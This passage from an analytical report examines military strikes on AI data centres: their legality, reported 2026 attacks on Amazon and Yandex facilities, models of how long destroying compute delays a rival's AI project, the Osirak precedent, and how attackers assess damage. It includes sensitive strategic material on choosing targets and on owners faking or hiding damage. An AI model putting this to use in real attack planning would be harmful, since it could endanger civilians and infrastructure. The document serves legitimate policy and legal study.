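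A broader American theory could make more of the AI industry a lawful target. The United States has long held that states at war may attack "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil exports that pay for a war, even if they don't contribute directly to the fighting. Most other states and many lawyers reject this. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* describes how Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil has revived the argument. Applied to AI, the theory might cover a company whose profits and taxes help finance a war. The United States would be the most exposed, since it has the largest AI industry.

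Treating a rival's "AI project" as a single target also conflicts with how the law assesses targets. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, about Ukrainian strikes on a Russian retailer, summarises the military lawyer Michael Schmitt's position that an attacker must assess each object separately, so a finding about one warehouse doesn't settle the status of the next. In his view, economic, financial and psychological advantages don't count, nor does pressure on the enemy to give up. A planner who wanted to attack ten sites belonging to one AI company would therefore need to justify each attack separately.

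### Whether a file is an object

These rules mostly protect people and objects, and lawyers disagree about whether a computer file is an object. The *Tallinn Manual* gives the majority view of its experts that data is not an object, because it is intangible. The ICRC argues that civilians would lose much of their protection under that view, since deleting medical or tax records can do more harm than destroying the computers that hold them.

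The disagreement over whether data is an object matters for cyberattacks on AI. If data is not an object, an operation that only deleted a civilian company's model weights might not count as an attack on a civilian object, in which case some of the main restrictions on targeting would not apply. If data is an object, the weights have the same protection as the company's buildings. But UNIDIR points out that military data could then be a military objective in its own right, which might give an enemy a reason to attack the data centre that holds it.

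### The Gulf strikes

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres are a real-world test of these rules. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel and several Gulf states. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, causing fires and power cuts. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security could not tell whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site or at something nearby. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates the strikes to 2 March.

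Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the attacks impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain at the same time. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Amazon told customers to back up their data and move their work to other regions.

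Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and gave a military reason, but accounts of that reason differ. According to Hickey and colleagues, the Guards said that the sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. If true, that would matter legally. Iranian state television said that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in those activities. This is an admission that Iran did not know their role, and Just Security notes that an attacker has to establish what a target is before hitting it.

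Nobody has published evidence that any military was using these data centres. UNIDIR found none, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also says the public record does not settle the matter. Amazon has a Pentagon contract for cloud services, but US rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases, so moving it to Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special permission. Just Security considers it more likely that a military would use such sites to run AI near the battlefield, where fast responses matter, than to store files. That is only a reason to suspect military use, and Iran has not shown that it had better information.

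Iran may have had other reasons for choosing the sites. Murphy (2026), a doctoral student in international affairs, thinks they may have been targets of opportunity, since they were large and had no air defences of their own. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the strikes fit an Iranian effort to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air-defence missiles and imposing economic costs. Using up those missiles would help Iran militarily, but launching the drones would do that whether or not they destroyed a data centre. The economic costs would not count as a military advantage on Schmitt's view.

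Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security, more cautiously, says they were unlawful if no armed force was using the sites or almost certain to do so. If one was, it says, outsiders lack the information to judge whether the strikes were proportionate. American and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers, but there is too little information to judge those strikes. Georgia Tech reports that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March.

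On 31 March, Iranian state media named a dozen American companies as future targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Amazon lost a second Bahrain zone in April, possibly because of the reported strike. Its whole Bahrain region went offline, but most customers there had already moved.

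On 15 September, Amazon declared lost any data that remained in Bahrain or that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The company said the damage in Bahrain was greater than its backup arrangements could withstand. Amazon was still working on the two other UAE zones. Its next update on Bahrain was due in early 2027, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

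In October, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf if the United States and Israel attacked again. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure* quotes him as saying that nobody could attack Iran's "economic lifelines" and treat the economic infrastructure behind those attacks as immune. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, repeated the threat. Rezaei's argument is about fairness and economic pressure, so it doesn't show that any particular site is a military objective. Even if Iran were acting in self-defence, it would still have to choose lawful targets.

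By the end of November, Iran's top security official had told CNN that Tehran would also target AI facilities under construction in the Middle East (i24NEWS, *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes*, 2026). These sites would be hard to justify as military objectives because they are not yet in use, and Iran would need strong evidence that they would serve a military purpose. The UAE, which is reconsidering its plans for a large AI campus, cannot rely on this legal protection.

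### How much harm an attacker has to foresee

Most of the harm in the Gulf reached people nowhere near the fires. Just Security says an attacker has to consider indirect harm if it is foreseeable and leads to death, injury or physical damage. Failed hospital systems could qualify, and losing access to money for long enough to go hungry would. Inconvenience, such as an afternoon without a banking app, does not count. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service can count as harm by itself.

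Moffet and Travers are concerned about wider consequences. Hospitals may keep patient records in a shared data centre, software there may control water supplies and desalination, and aid agencies need the cloud to organise relief. Special rules already protect things that civilians need to survive, and they suggest that an attack on the computers these things depend on could also break those rules. This is convincing for a water plant that stops without its remote software, but a plant with manual controls might keep running, and an attacker could not tell which kind it was from a map of data centres.

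Cloud companies rarely reveal which customers are in which building, so an attacker could claim that it did not know a hospital was there. That excuse became weaker after the Gulf outages of March 2026. A military planner should now expect a large commercial cloud to serve banks and perhaps hospitals, even without knowing which ones. The 2021 fire at a French data centre owned by OVHcloud, which took down more than 3.6 million web pages, had already shown how many people could depend on one site.

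The harm can also cross borders. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto and Oxford universities, reports that the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, and that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova appear to rely on the company's services. Foreseeable injury to civilians in those countries belongs in the same assessment as injury to civilians in Russia.

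Backups reduce both the harm to civilians and the attacker's gain. UNIDIR says that the existence of backups should not affect whether an attack offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that the advantage can still exist, but says it may be small, which matters for proportionality. Suppose an army keeps copies of its data in three places and a clinic keeps its records in only one. If the attacker destroys the building they share, the army will lose almost nothing, but the clinic could lose all its records.

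Attacking an isolated training cluster would probably cause less knock-on harm than attacking a cloud region, because few people depend on an unfinished model from day to day. The attack would therefore be easier to justify as proportionate, but a civilian laboratory would probably still fail the two-part test for a military objective. A cloud region in military use is more likely to pass that test, but attacking it could harm far more civilians. Operators often train models and serve customers in the same facility, so an attacker may face both problems.

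### Data centres in third countries

An army can rent computers in a neutral country far from the war, and UNIDIR warns that this could tempt an enemy to attack them there. The Hague rules of 1907 make neutral territory inviolable. Some states claim an exception if the neutral government is unwilling or unable to stop one side's military use of its territory, but others dispute this. An attacker would at least have a strong reason to ask that government to end the military use before considering force.

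The 1907 rules also let a neutral country leave its telegraph and telephone cables open to both sides. A cloud company could argue that its service is the modern equivalent. This argument is persuasive when the company only relays messages, but less so when its machines analyse intelligence or help to choose targets.

In Just Security's view, Iran's attacks on sites in the UAE and Bahrain that were not American bases created armed conflicts between Iran and those two states. The strikes therefore had to meet the ordinary rules on targets, and neutrality did not settle whether they were lawful. In a peacetime attack on an AI project that rented computers in another country, the host country would have its own complaint under the UN Charter. If the strike amounted to an armed attack, the host could lawfully defend itself, even if it had never taken a side.

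### Smoke and pollution

Many data centres are close to where people live, and attacks on them can spread pollution. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from the British non-profit Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks by 17 October 2026. It says that coverage has focused on lost services and that the pollution risks to nearby communities are poorly understood.

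HeadTopics' *우크라이나 데이터센터 폭격, 환경오염 위험성 경고*, a Korean summary of that analysis, lists several hazards. Fuel and oil from emergency generators can contaminate soil and water, and their smoke can contain polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, some of which cause cancer. Damaged batteries can release toxic gases and metals such as lead, nickel and cobalt. Burning cables and plastics can produce dioxins, and some fire-fighting chemicals can form hydrogen fluoride, which is highly corrosive. These are possible effects of a fire, not measurements of what people breathed after a particular strike.

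An attacker has to include foreseeable injuries from smoke or polluted water in the proportionality assessment, even if the building is entirely military. But CEOBS says there is far too little data to estimate the danger properly. Remote sites would expose fewer people to smoke, but polluted water could still travel. An attacker would also often not know what the building contained.

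## How much time an attack would buy

An attack would risk war and harm civilians, and the attacker would hope to gain time in return. A rival that keeps its engineers, money and a copy of its model weights can rebuild, so even a successful attack would probably only delay its AI project. The length of the delay depends on the damage and on how the rival responds.

### A model of the delay

Much of the argument over MAIM is about whether a government would dare to attack. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates that an attack would delay the rival by roughly one to five years. Its author concludes that relying on attacks to hold off superintelligence indefinitely would be very risky.

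The model starts from the "effective compute" a rival needs to train a superintelligence, or an earlier system that can outdo human AI researchers. Effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A developer that learns to train the same AI system with half the calculation doubles its effective compute without adding chips.

The author then combines a forecast of the world's AI compute with estimates of the American and Chinese shares. China's share falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, because the author assumes the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and foreign rental. The author takes a model of progress in methods from the AI Futures Project (AIFP), a forecasting group. In that model, more compute speeds up progress because researchers need computers for experiments and increasingly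 use AI systems to do the research. The author then removes compute from the forecast to produce a second timeline, and the delay is the gap between the two.

The scenarios fall into three classes:

| Class | What the rival loses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either much of its present compute or much of its future supply | Very little delay in the first case; a peak delay nearly ten times as long in the second, but only if the attack comes early |
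| Medium | Both | A peak delay not much longer, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then most of its new compute every month | The longest delay |

In the scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. A delay near the top of the one-to-five-year range therefore seems to require an earlier attack, when there would be less evidence that the rival's project was dangerous. Even by a conservative count, the larger attacks would target several dozen sites in a nuclear power's homeland.

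The model also assumes that the rival keeps building on its original schedule. The author admits that private investors and insurers would hesitate to pay for more data centres after an attack, so the government might have to. If the government didn't pay, the delay would be longer than the model's estimate.

### Lost chips and lost deliveries

A simple calculation explains why destroying most of a country's compute may achieve so little. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a country's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which sales of new chips have been growing, and that an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. Set the level just before the attack at 1. If every chip that the country had planned to install still arrives on time, its compute after *t* years is

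*K*(*t*) = 2.5^*t* − 0.9.

The country's computing capacity returns to its old level when 2.5^*t* = 1.9, so *t* = ln(1.9) / ln(2.5), or about 8 months. The attack delays growth to *L* times the old level by ln(1 + 0.9/*L*) / ln(2.5) years. At ten times the old level, the delay is only about five weeks, because the missing chips would by then have been a small part of the total.

The result is very different if growth has to restart from the surviving tenth. Compute is then 0.1 × 2.5^*t*, and the country stays ln(10) / ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years, behind its old schedule at every level. The initial damage is the same in both cases. The difference is that in the second one, the country also receives only a tenth of the chips it had planned to add. If it received half of them, the delay would settle at about nine months:

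| Compute level (before the attack = 1) | Delay if all planned chips arrive | If half arrive | If a tenth arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 13 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 5 months | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 4 days | 9 months | 2.5 years |

A country with secure suppliers is therefore near the first column, and one that exporters have shut out is nearer the last. The first column is probably too optimistic for any country at war, because new chips also need buildings, power and cooling. Amazon, which had no trouble with export controls, was still repairing sites in the Gulf more than six months after the Iranian strikes.

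Even a country that quickly regains its old level loses some work. In the first column, the country does 55 per cent less calculation than planned in the year after the attack, and 22 per cent less the year after. A developer could make up the lost calculation later, but it would have run fewer experiments in the meantime.

The arithmetic leaves out many other factors, which could shorten or lengthen the delay. Surviving weights would shorten it, because the developer could use its best model for research as soon as it found some chips. But the weights help only if the developer trusts them. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American training runs, or just claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. Checking the models could take months even if China was bluffing.

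The delay would be longer if engineers left the country, joined the armed forces or died in the war. But a government that treats AI as a matter of survival may spend more on it than companies had planned. If the extra spending raised growth from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, a country that restarted at a tenth of its previous level would return to its old trend after about seven years.

An economic collapse would slow construction, since data centres are expensive and a government at war has other uses for money and electricity. Even a war elsewhere could do so. In April 2026, while the Strait of Hormuz remained largely closed to shipping, Epoch AI considered how a long conflict could disrupt the production of AI chips and data centres. It thought the war was much less likely to affect the supply of labour and data.

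### Pooling the chips that survive

A government can also reduce the delay by taking chips from other users and giving them to its leading AI project. In the delay model, nine-tenths of all surviving and future compute goes to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses it only for research and training. This almost cancels the effect of a medium attack.

Suppose the leading company has 20 per cent of the country's compute and uses 37 per cent of its share to serve customers, as in the model. That leaves 12.6 per cent of the national total for research. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute and the leading project gets nine-tenths of what remains, the project has 9 per cent of the original total, which is 29 per cent less research compute than before. If the attack destroys only 80 per cent, the project has 18 per cent of the original total, over 40 per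 cent more than before.

In some of the minimal scenarios, the attack speeds up the rival's project. The author calls this "involuntary industrial policy" and gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which might reduce the supply of chips to the United States but also frighten Washington into giving the leading laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

Pooling helps less if compute is already concentrated in one project. If the leading company in the example had started with 60 per cent of the national total, an attack that destroyed 90 per cent would leave it with about a quarter of its former research compute. The surviving chips might also be of different types and scattered across buildings without fast connections between them, which would make them easier to use for many separate experiments than for a single large training run. Banks and hospitals would object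 to losing their computers, and the armed forces might want the same chips for the war.

The comparison also depends on what the government would have done without the attack. If it was about to pool the country's compute anyway, the attack did not cause the offset, and the delay is longer than these figures imply. The author thinks the same fears that might lead one state to attack would encourage the other to take control of its AI companies. An attacker might therefore expect pooling whether or not it attacks.

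### Better methods as a substitute for chips

Engineers can also make up for lost compute by using what they have more efficiently. Suppose that better methods would normally triple the value of each unit of compute every year, while hardware grows 2.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year. Take a model that the developer would have been able to train one year after the attack, and assume that hardware growth restarts from a surviving tenth. The delay depends on what happens to research into methods:

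- If the research continues as before, the developer is ln(10) / ln(7.5) years late, or about 14 months.
- If the research stops, the developer has to make up the missing year of progress with hardware as well, and is about 3.7 years late.

More efficient training methods would probably make up for some of the lost hardware, but not all of it. Engineers would still know the methods they had already developed, and a shortage of chips would give them more reason to look for savings. But they usually have to test an idea on a large cluster before they can trust it with an expensive training run. In some models of AI progress, the compute available for experiments is the only input that matters, so an attack on hardware also slows the research meant to compensate for it. Other models give more weight to researchers, human or artificial, and predict that progress would continue with fewer machines.

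Methods can also spread between countries. If a company publishes an improvement, a rival that has lost its chips can use it without running the experiments itself. The attacker could prevent some of this by keeping its own discoveries secret, but developers elsewhere might still publish theirs.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The delay model relies on AIFP's forecast that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. The model's author says that states cannot hold off superintelligence indefinitely "so long as an intelligence explosion dynamic holds", because methods will improve too quickly. The forecast has some support. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their claims and found empirical support for rapid progress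 towards fully automated research, but was more cautious about how much faster AI would then improve.

How much an attack could slow an intelligence explosion depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, AIFP estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds when compute is lost, destroying 90 per cent of it would at first cut research to about a fifth of its previous speed.

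The effect on the finishing date can be worked out from three quantities. Let *f* be the speed-up from ten times as much compute, *G* the yearly growth in research speed as compute grows 2.5-fold, and *N* the number of years of research left when the attack comes. The research then takes

*T* = ln(1 + *f* × (*G*^*N* − 1)) / ln(*G*)

years, and the delay is *T* − *N*. With *f* = 5, *G* is about 1.9. The table assumes that growth restarts from a surviving tenth and that the rival does not pool its chips. Only the middle row uses AIFP's estimate.

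| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Delay with 1 month of research left | With 1 year left | With 3 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 month | 9 months | 19 months |
| 5-fold | 3.5 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 24 months | 29 months |

No entry in the table can exceed 2.5 years, which is how far behind the hardware itself is. The 20 months in the middle of the table would fall to about 4.5 months if all the planned chips still arrived. This calculation is much simpler than the delay model, but its results are consistent with the model's finding that a late attack gains less than three years.

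The table also shows that an attack would gain the least time when it looks most urgent, with a rival a month from superintelligence. If AI speeds up research only a little, the rival will take longer to reach superintelligence, and losing hardware may delay it for longer. But the rival is then less likely to leap ahead of everyone else, so there is less reason to attack it.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines a future in which both effects are extreme. In that future, the United States and China have adopted Plan A, AIFP's proposal to pause improvements in AI software while continuing to build computers. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040, with another hundredfold increase, it might take less than a day. Under the plan,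 each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them in response to a violation.

AIFP estimates that destroying 90 per cent of the compute in 2033 would gain two months, turning two weeks into about ten. To get even that, the attacker would have to notice the violation and respond within days. Forethought points out that the violator could also send its weights and new methods elsewhere before the attack, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. If it had factories run by advanced AI, it could replace its data centres quickly. To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy most of the violator's physical economy as well, and Forethought doubts that a government would do that.

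### Osirak

There has been no attack on a leading AI project, so people debating the question often draw on attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the most disputed example. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but historians and strategists still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Supporters of the Israeli attack on Osirak point to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait nine years later. A 2011 Wall Street Journal editorial argued that the United States could never have stood up to Saddam Hussein then without the attack. The editorial, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), accepted that an attack on Iran might gain only a few years but argued that they would be worth having. Israel has claimed a delay of at least ten years, according to +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi*,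 which disputes the claim.

The critics doubt that the reactor was as important as Israel believed. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that it was poorly suited to making plutonium for a weapon. USC Dornsife reports that France, which supplied the reactor, had promised to shut it down if it detected work on weapons. Richard Betts, a former adviser to the CIA, wrote in 2006 that Iraq could not have made a bomb with the reactor alone and did not need it to make one. In the same passage, reprinted by the New Statesman, he said there was no evidence of a delay and that the attack might have accelerated the programme.

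The attack also changed how Iraq pursued the bomb. The Duelfer Report, by the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after 2003, says that losing the reactor "compelled" Iraq to start a more secret uranium enrichment programme by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). The political scientist Colin Kahl says that Saddam devoted significantly more resources to the effort and that Iraqi scientists took the opportunity to organise it better (quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?*, 2012). According to the journalist Bob Woodward, the secret programme involved 5,000 people.

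*Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by Braut-Hegghammer based on new Iraqi sources, gives the most balanced account. She found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also caused it to start a covert weapons programme. Despite gross inefficiencies, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. This is hard to reconcile with a ten-year delay, because Iraq would then have reached the same threshold in 1981 without the attack, before the reactor had started operating.

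The two sides are partly measuring different things. An attack can make a weapon take longer to build and also make a government more determined to build it. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the attack, so people who think Saddam would have built a bomb anyway see a delay, while those who think he would have pursued one without much determination see a provocation.

The comparison with AI works best on this second point. An attack on a company's data centres could turn a commercial project into a secret government one, much as the delay model's author expects. But Iraq's nuclear effort was small and disorganised before the attack, so it had plenty of room to grow. The largest AI developers already spend enormous sums, so urgency might add less. A secret AI programme would also be hard to hide for as long as leading models need very large clusters. Finally, an AI developer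 could keep copies of its trained models away from the data centres, whereas Iraq had no finished bomb to preserve.

### What the time is worth

In a 2010 newspaper article about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asked what an attack would buy time to do. She saw three options after an attack: more strikes, containment or regime change. She wrote that in Iraq between 1991 and 2003, air strikes were largely ineffective, containment crumbled and regime change was a disaster.

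Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would use the time gained by an attack on AI infrastructure to develop ways to check on each other. Researchers could also use it to work on keeping superintelligence under control. On this view, a delay of two or three years might be enough.

But the delay model's author calls delays caused by an attack "low quality", because an attack would give the rival's government good reason to move its AI projects into protected sites under military control and to put weapons ahead of safety. Scientists from the two countries might no longer be able to meet. Negotiators would be trying to agree on inspections while the attacked country was rebuilding, and that country would have a strong incentive to cheat.

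Suppose that in peacetime the two governments have a 20 per cent chance each year of reaching an agreement that holds, and that after an attack this falls to 5 per cent. Two years gained by an attack would then give about a 10 per cent chance of an agreement, half the chance in a single year of peace. These numbers are invented. A frightening crisis might instead make governments more willing to compromise, as the Cuban missile crisis did for a time, and an advocate of attack would have to expect a similar effect.

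People who worry mainly about controlling superintelligence also disagree about how much a short delay would help. Two extra years could be useful, even with poor cooperation, to someone who thinks the technical problem is nearly solved. But someone who expects superintelligence in 5 to 15 years and a solution in 50 would see almost no benefit in two extra years unless the delay led to a much longer pause.

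For a government that worries about losing a race, a short delay could matter far more. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The delays in the model are about that long. If a rival is six months ahead and an attack sets it back a year, the attacker ends up six months ahead. The rival would then fear losing, as the attacker did, and have the same reason to strike back.

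The attacker might not end up ahead, because retaliation could destroy its own data centres. In Forethought's scenario for 2040, China has 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 per cent. If they destroyed each other's data centres, both would have to rely on chips they had in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. China would also suffer from an attack that reduced the world's supply of advanced chips, because it depends on imported and smuggled ones.

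A country that keeps up by copying its rival has a further reason to hesitate before attacking. If China relied on stealing American models, as Wildeford and Delaney think it could, and delayed the American project by a year, it would also wait a year longer for the next model worth stealing.

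## How an attacker would judge the damage

To estimate how long the attack would delay the rival, the attacker would first have to find out what share of the rival's compute it destroyed. Armed forces call this work battle damage assessment. The attacker estimates what was physically damaged, what stopped working and what the opponent can no longer do. Intelligence staff do most of this work, and American doctrine applies the same method to cyber operations and bombing.

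The US Department of Defense (2018) defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary", so an attack can wreck a building and still fail if the building's work continues elsewhere. Analysts therefore assess damage in three phases. They estimate how much of the structure and equipment is broken (physical damage assessment), then judge whether the target can still do its job (functional damage assessment) and whether the opponent's wider system can manage without it (target system assessment). *Battle damage assessment*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises the American guidance as a list of questions, including whether to recommend another attack.

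American analysts have found it hard to assess damage even to ordinary targets. A Pentagon review of the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and 1998 and Yugoslavia in 1999 found that damage assessment had improved, but analysts' training was still a problem and commanders still needed faster and more accurate reports on fixed targets. A data centre is a fixed target, although its owner can move its contents.

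### Signs of damage and their other causes

Most of the signs that an attack has disabled an AI site have at least one innocent explanation, and an owner could fake some of them:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt or holed roof | The fire missed the halls with the accelerators | The owner leaves the roof unrepaired so that the site looks dead |
| No heat or power use | Engineers switched the site off as a precaution, or the local grid failed | The owner keeps the site dark and runs the machines elsewhere |
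| Less network traffic | The owner suspended low-priority work | The owner routes traffic through another company |
| Company reports heavy losses | It has not finished checking and fears the worst | It hopes to avoid a second attack |
| Company reports that its machines survived | It has only checked that they switch on | It wants to calm investors and deny the attacker a success |
| Insider reports that training stopped | The run had an ordinary fault | The rival's security service controls the insider |
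| No new model appears | The developer changed its plans | The developer uses the model in secret |

Analysts assess physical damage by comparing images from before and after the attack. A collapsed building is easy to interpret, but if only part of a roof has burned, they have to know which halls held the accelerators. Suppose a site has nine buildings and an attack hits five. If the chips were spread evenly, about 56 per cent of them were in buildings that were hit. If they were all in two buildings, the attack may have reached anywhere from none to all of them. Images of lorries at the gate don't show whether the chips survived, because a load of scrap looks much like a load of working servers from above.

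Heat and power use are better evidence of lost function. A thermal image should show when a large cluster stops, but not why. Network traffic is useful for a cloud site, whose customers notice within minutes when it fails. It is much less useful for a laboratory, because a training run keeps most of its communication inside the building, so a developer could lose its largest cluster without any obvious change on the public internet.

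The effect on the wider system takes longest to judge. A model that appears three months after an attack may have finished training before the attack, or the developer may have trained it on rented machines. An engineer who knows whether the run has restarted could settle the question in one conversation, but may not know about a copy of the run at another site.

### The Yandex strikes in sequence

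Outsiders judging the damage from the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex in October 2026 had a baseline from 2021, when Yandex wrote on its company blog that two of its supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in its data centre in Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. The Czech site Volny reports that Galushkin contained 1,088 Nvidia A100 chips. Scaling that up by the machines' peak speeds gives about 3,700 chips for all three, or 15 per cent of the number in the cluster that probably trained GPT-4.

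On 8 October, Yandex's cloud service began reporting power problems at 1:31 a.m. Moscow time, and the company shut down its Sasovo site after a fire. The data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defence industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that the intended target might have been the data centre, the plant or both. Outsiders could describe the damage, but they couldn't tell whether the strike had succeeded because they didn't know the attacker's objective. That evening Yandex still could not confirm whether the equipment was recoverable, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*.

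Drones knocked out several modules at a site in Kaluga on 9 October. On 11 October they hit the Vladimir site, and Yandex suspended all work there. Search, maps, taxis and email were already coming back, but the cloud platform remained in emergency mode. The Insider (2026) reported on 12 October that nobody outside the company knew whether the supercomputers had survived. A source for the newspaper Kommersant expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive.

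Satellite images soon confirmed damage to the buildings. Airbus images from 12 October showed holes and soot on about a third of the Sasovo building, according to the Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 (2026). In Vladimir, images published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty showed hits on five of nine buildings. UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026) likewise describes damage to at least half of them.

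Claims about the supercomputers went further than the evidence. T-Invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, reported that all three might be out of service. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* also presented this as a possibility, but UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), also citing T-Invariant, reported that all three were shut down indefinitely and said that replacing the damaged accelerators would take years. One Volny article explained why Yandex could not rebuild Galushkin even with an unlimited budget. Another, *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*, attributed the claim to T-Invariant and noted that nobody had independently confirmed it. Most of the reports relied on T-Invariant, so a reader who saw the story on several sites might have wrongly thought it had several sources.

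**20 to 26 October.** Yandex restored the main functions of its advertising service on 20 October. By 23 October it had recovered access to 90.47 per cent of its cloud customers' data and opened a new site, Vedomosti (2026) reports. On 26 October the company commented on its supercomputers for the first time, saying that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them and was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). They were not yet running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Even by Yandex's account, the strikes had put the machines out of use for more than two weeks.

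By 10 November the company had recovered 97.16 per cent of customer data. It said the remaining 2.84 per cent was permanently lost because of critical equipment damage and missing backups. An analyst who had counted everything still unavailable on 23 October as destroyed would have overstated the permanent loss more than threefold. In the Gulf, by contrast, Amazon took six months to conclude that some data was gone.

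Reports also disagree on what the final figure measures. Vedomosti gives it as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. If Vedomosti is right and the three sites held half of the platform's data, they lost nearly 6 per cent of what they held. Yandex has not published how the data was distributed across its sites.

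### What outsiders can confirm

Satellite images and internet measurements show, independently of Yandex, that drones damaged buildings and that services failed. But the reports on whether the supercomputers survived rely on Yandex's press service, and Kommersant (2026) presented the company's statement of 26 October as a claim.

The statement is plausible for Sasovo, where about two-thirds of the building had no visible roof damage. It is harder to judge for Galushkin. Volny says the images showed both data sections of the Vladimir site out of operation, but a picture of a roof can show only that the roof was hit. A former head of Yandex in Ukraine estimated that the company had lost half or more of its computing power, but he no longer worked there, and lost computing power can mean machines that are only switched off.

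If the supercomputers restart, their owner could publish a new speed test, which would be much better evidence than a press release. A new language model would be weaker evidence, because Yandex could train at least some models without the three supercomputers. Shortly before the strikes, a Yandex executive told Forbes that the company automatically moves some servers from answering users' requests to training models at night, when demand falls (CNews (2026)).

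Yandex's financial disclosures are just as ambiguous. CNews reported that in late October the company withdrew its revenue and earnings forecasts for 2026 and said it was still assessing the damage, but planned no increase in capital spending. Yandex said it had already invested in reserve capacity and equipment. Russia's digital minister likewise said that Yandex had moved key systems to backup sites prepared in advance, according to ServerNews (2026). The lack of a planned increase could mean that Yandex lost few valuable machines, or that it lost many and could not buy replacements under sanctions.

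Reports disagree about when the strikes took place. The UA.News article on the supercomputers puts Kaluga on the night of 8 October, Sasovo on 9 October and Vladimir on 10 October. The usual dates are Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The two Vladimir dates may refer to the same night, dated once by its evening and once by its morning. That doesn't explain why UA.News puts Kaluga before Sasovo, and Yandex's outage notices for the Sasovo zone support the usual order. Cloudflare, an American internet company, dates the first strike to 7 October, probably because 1:31 on 8 October in Moscow was 22:31 on 7 October in Coordinated Universal Time. An analyst who mixed up these dates could mistake an image taken before a strike for one taken after it.

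### Misreading the traffic

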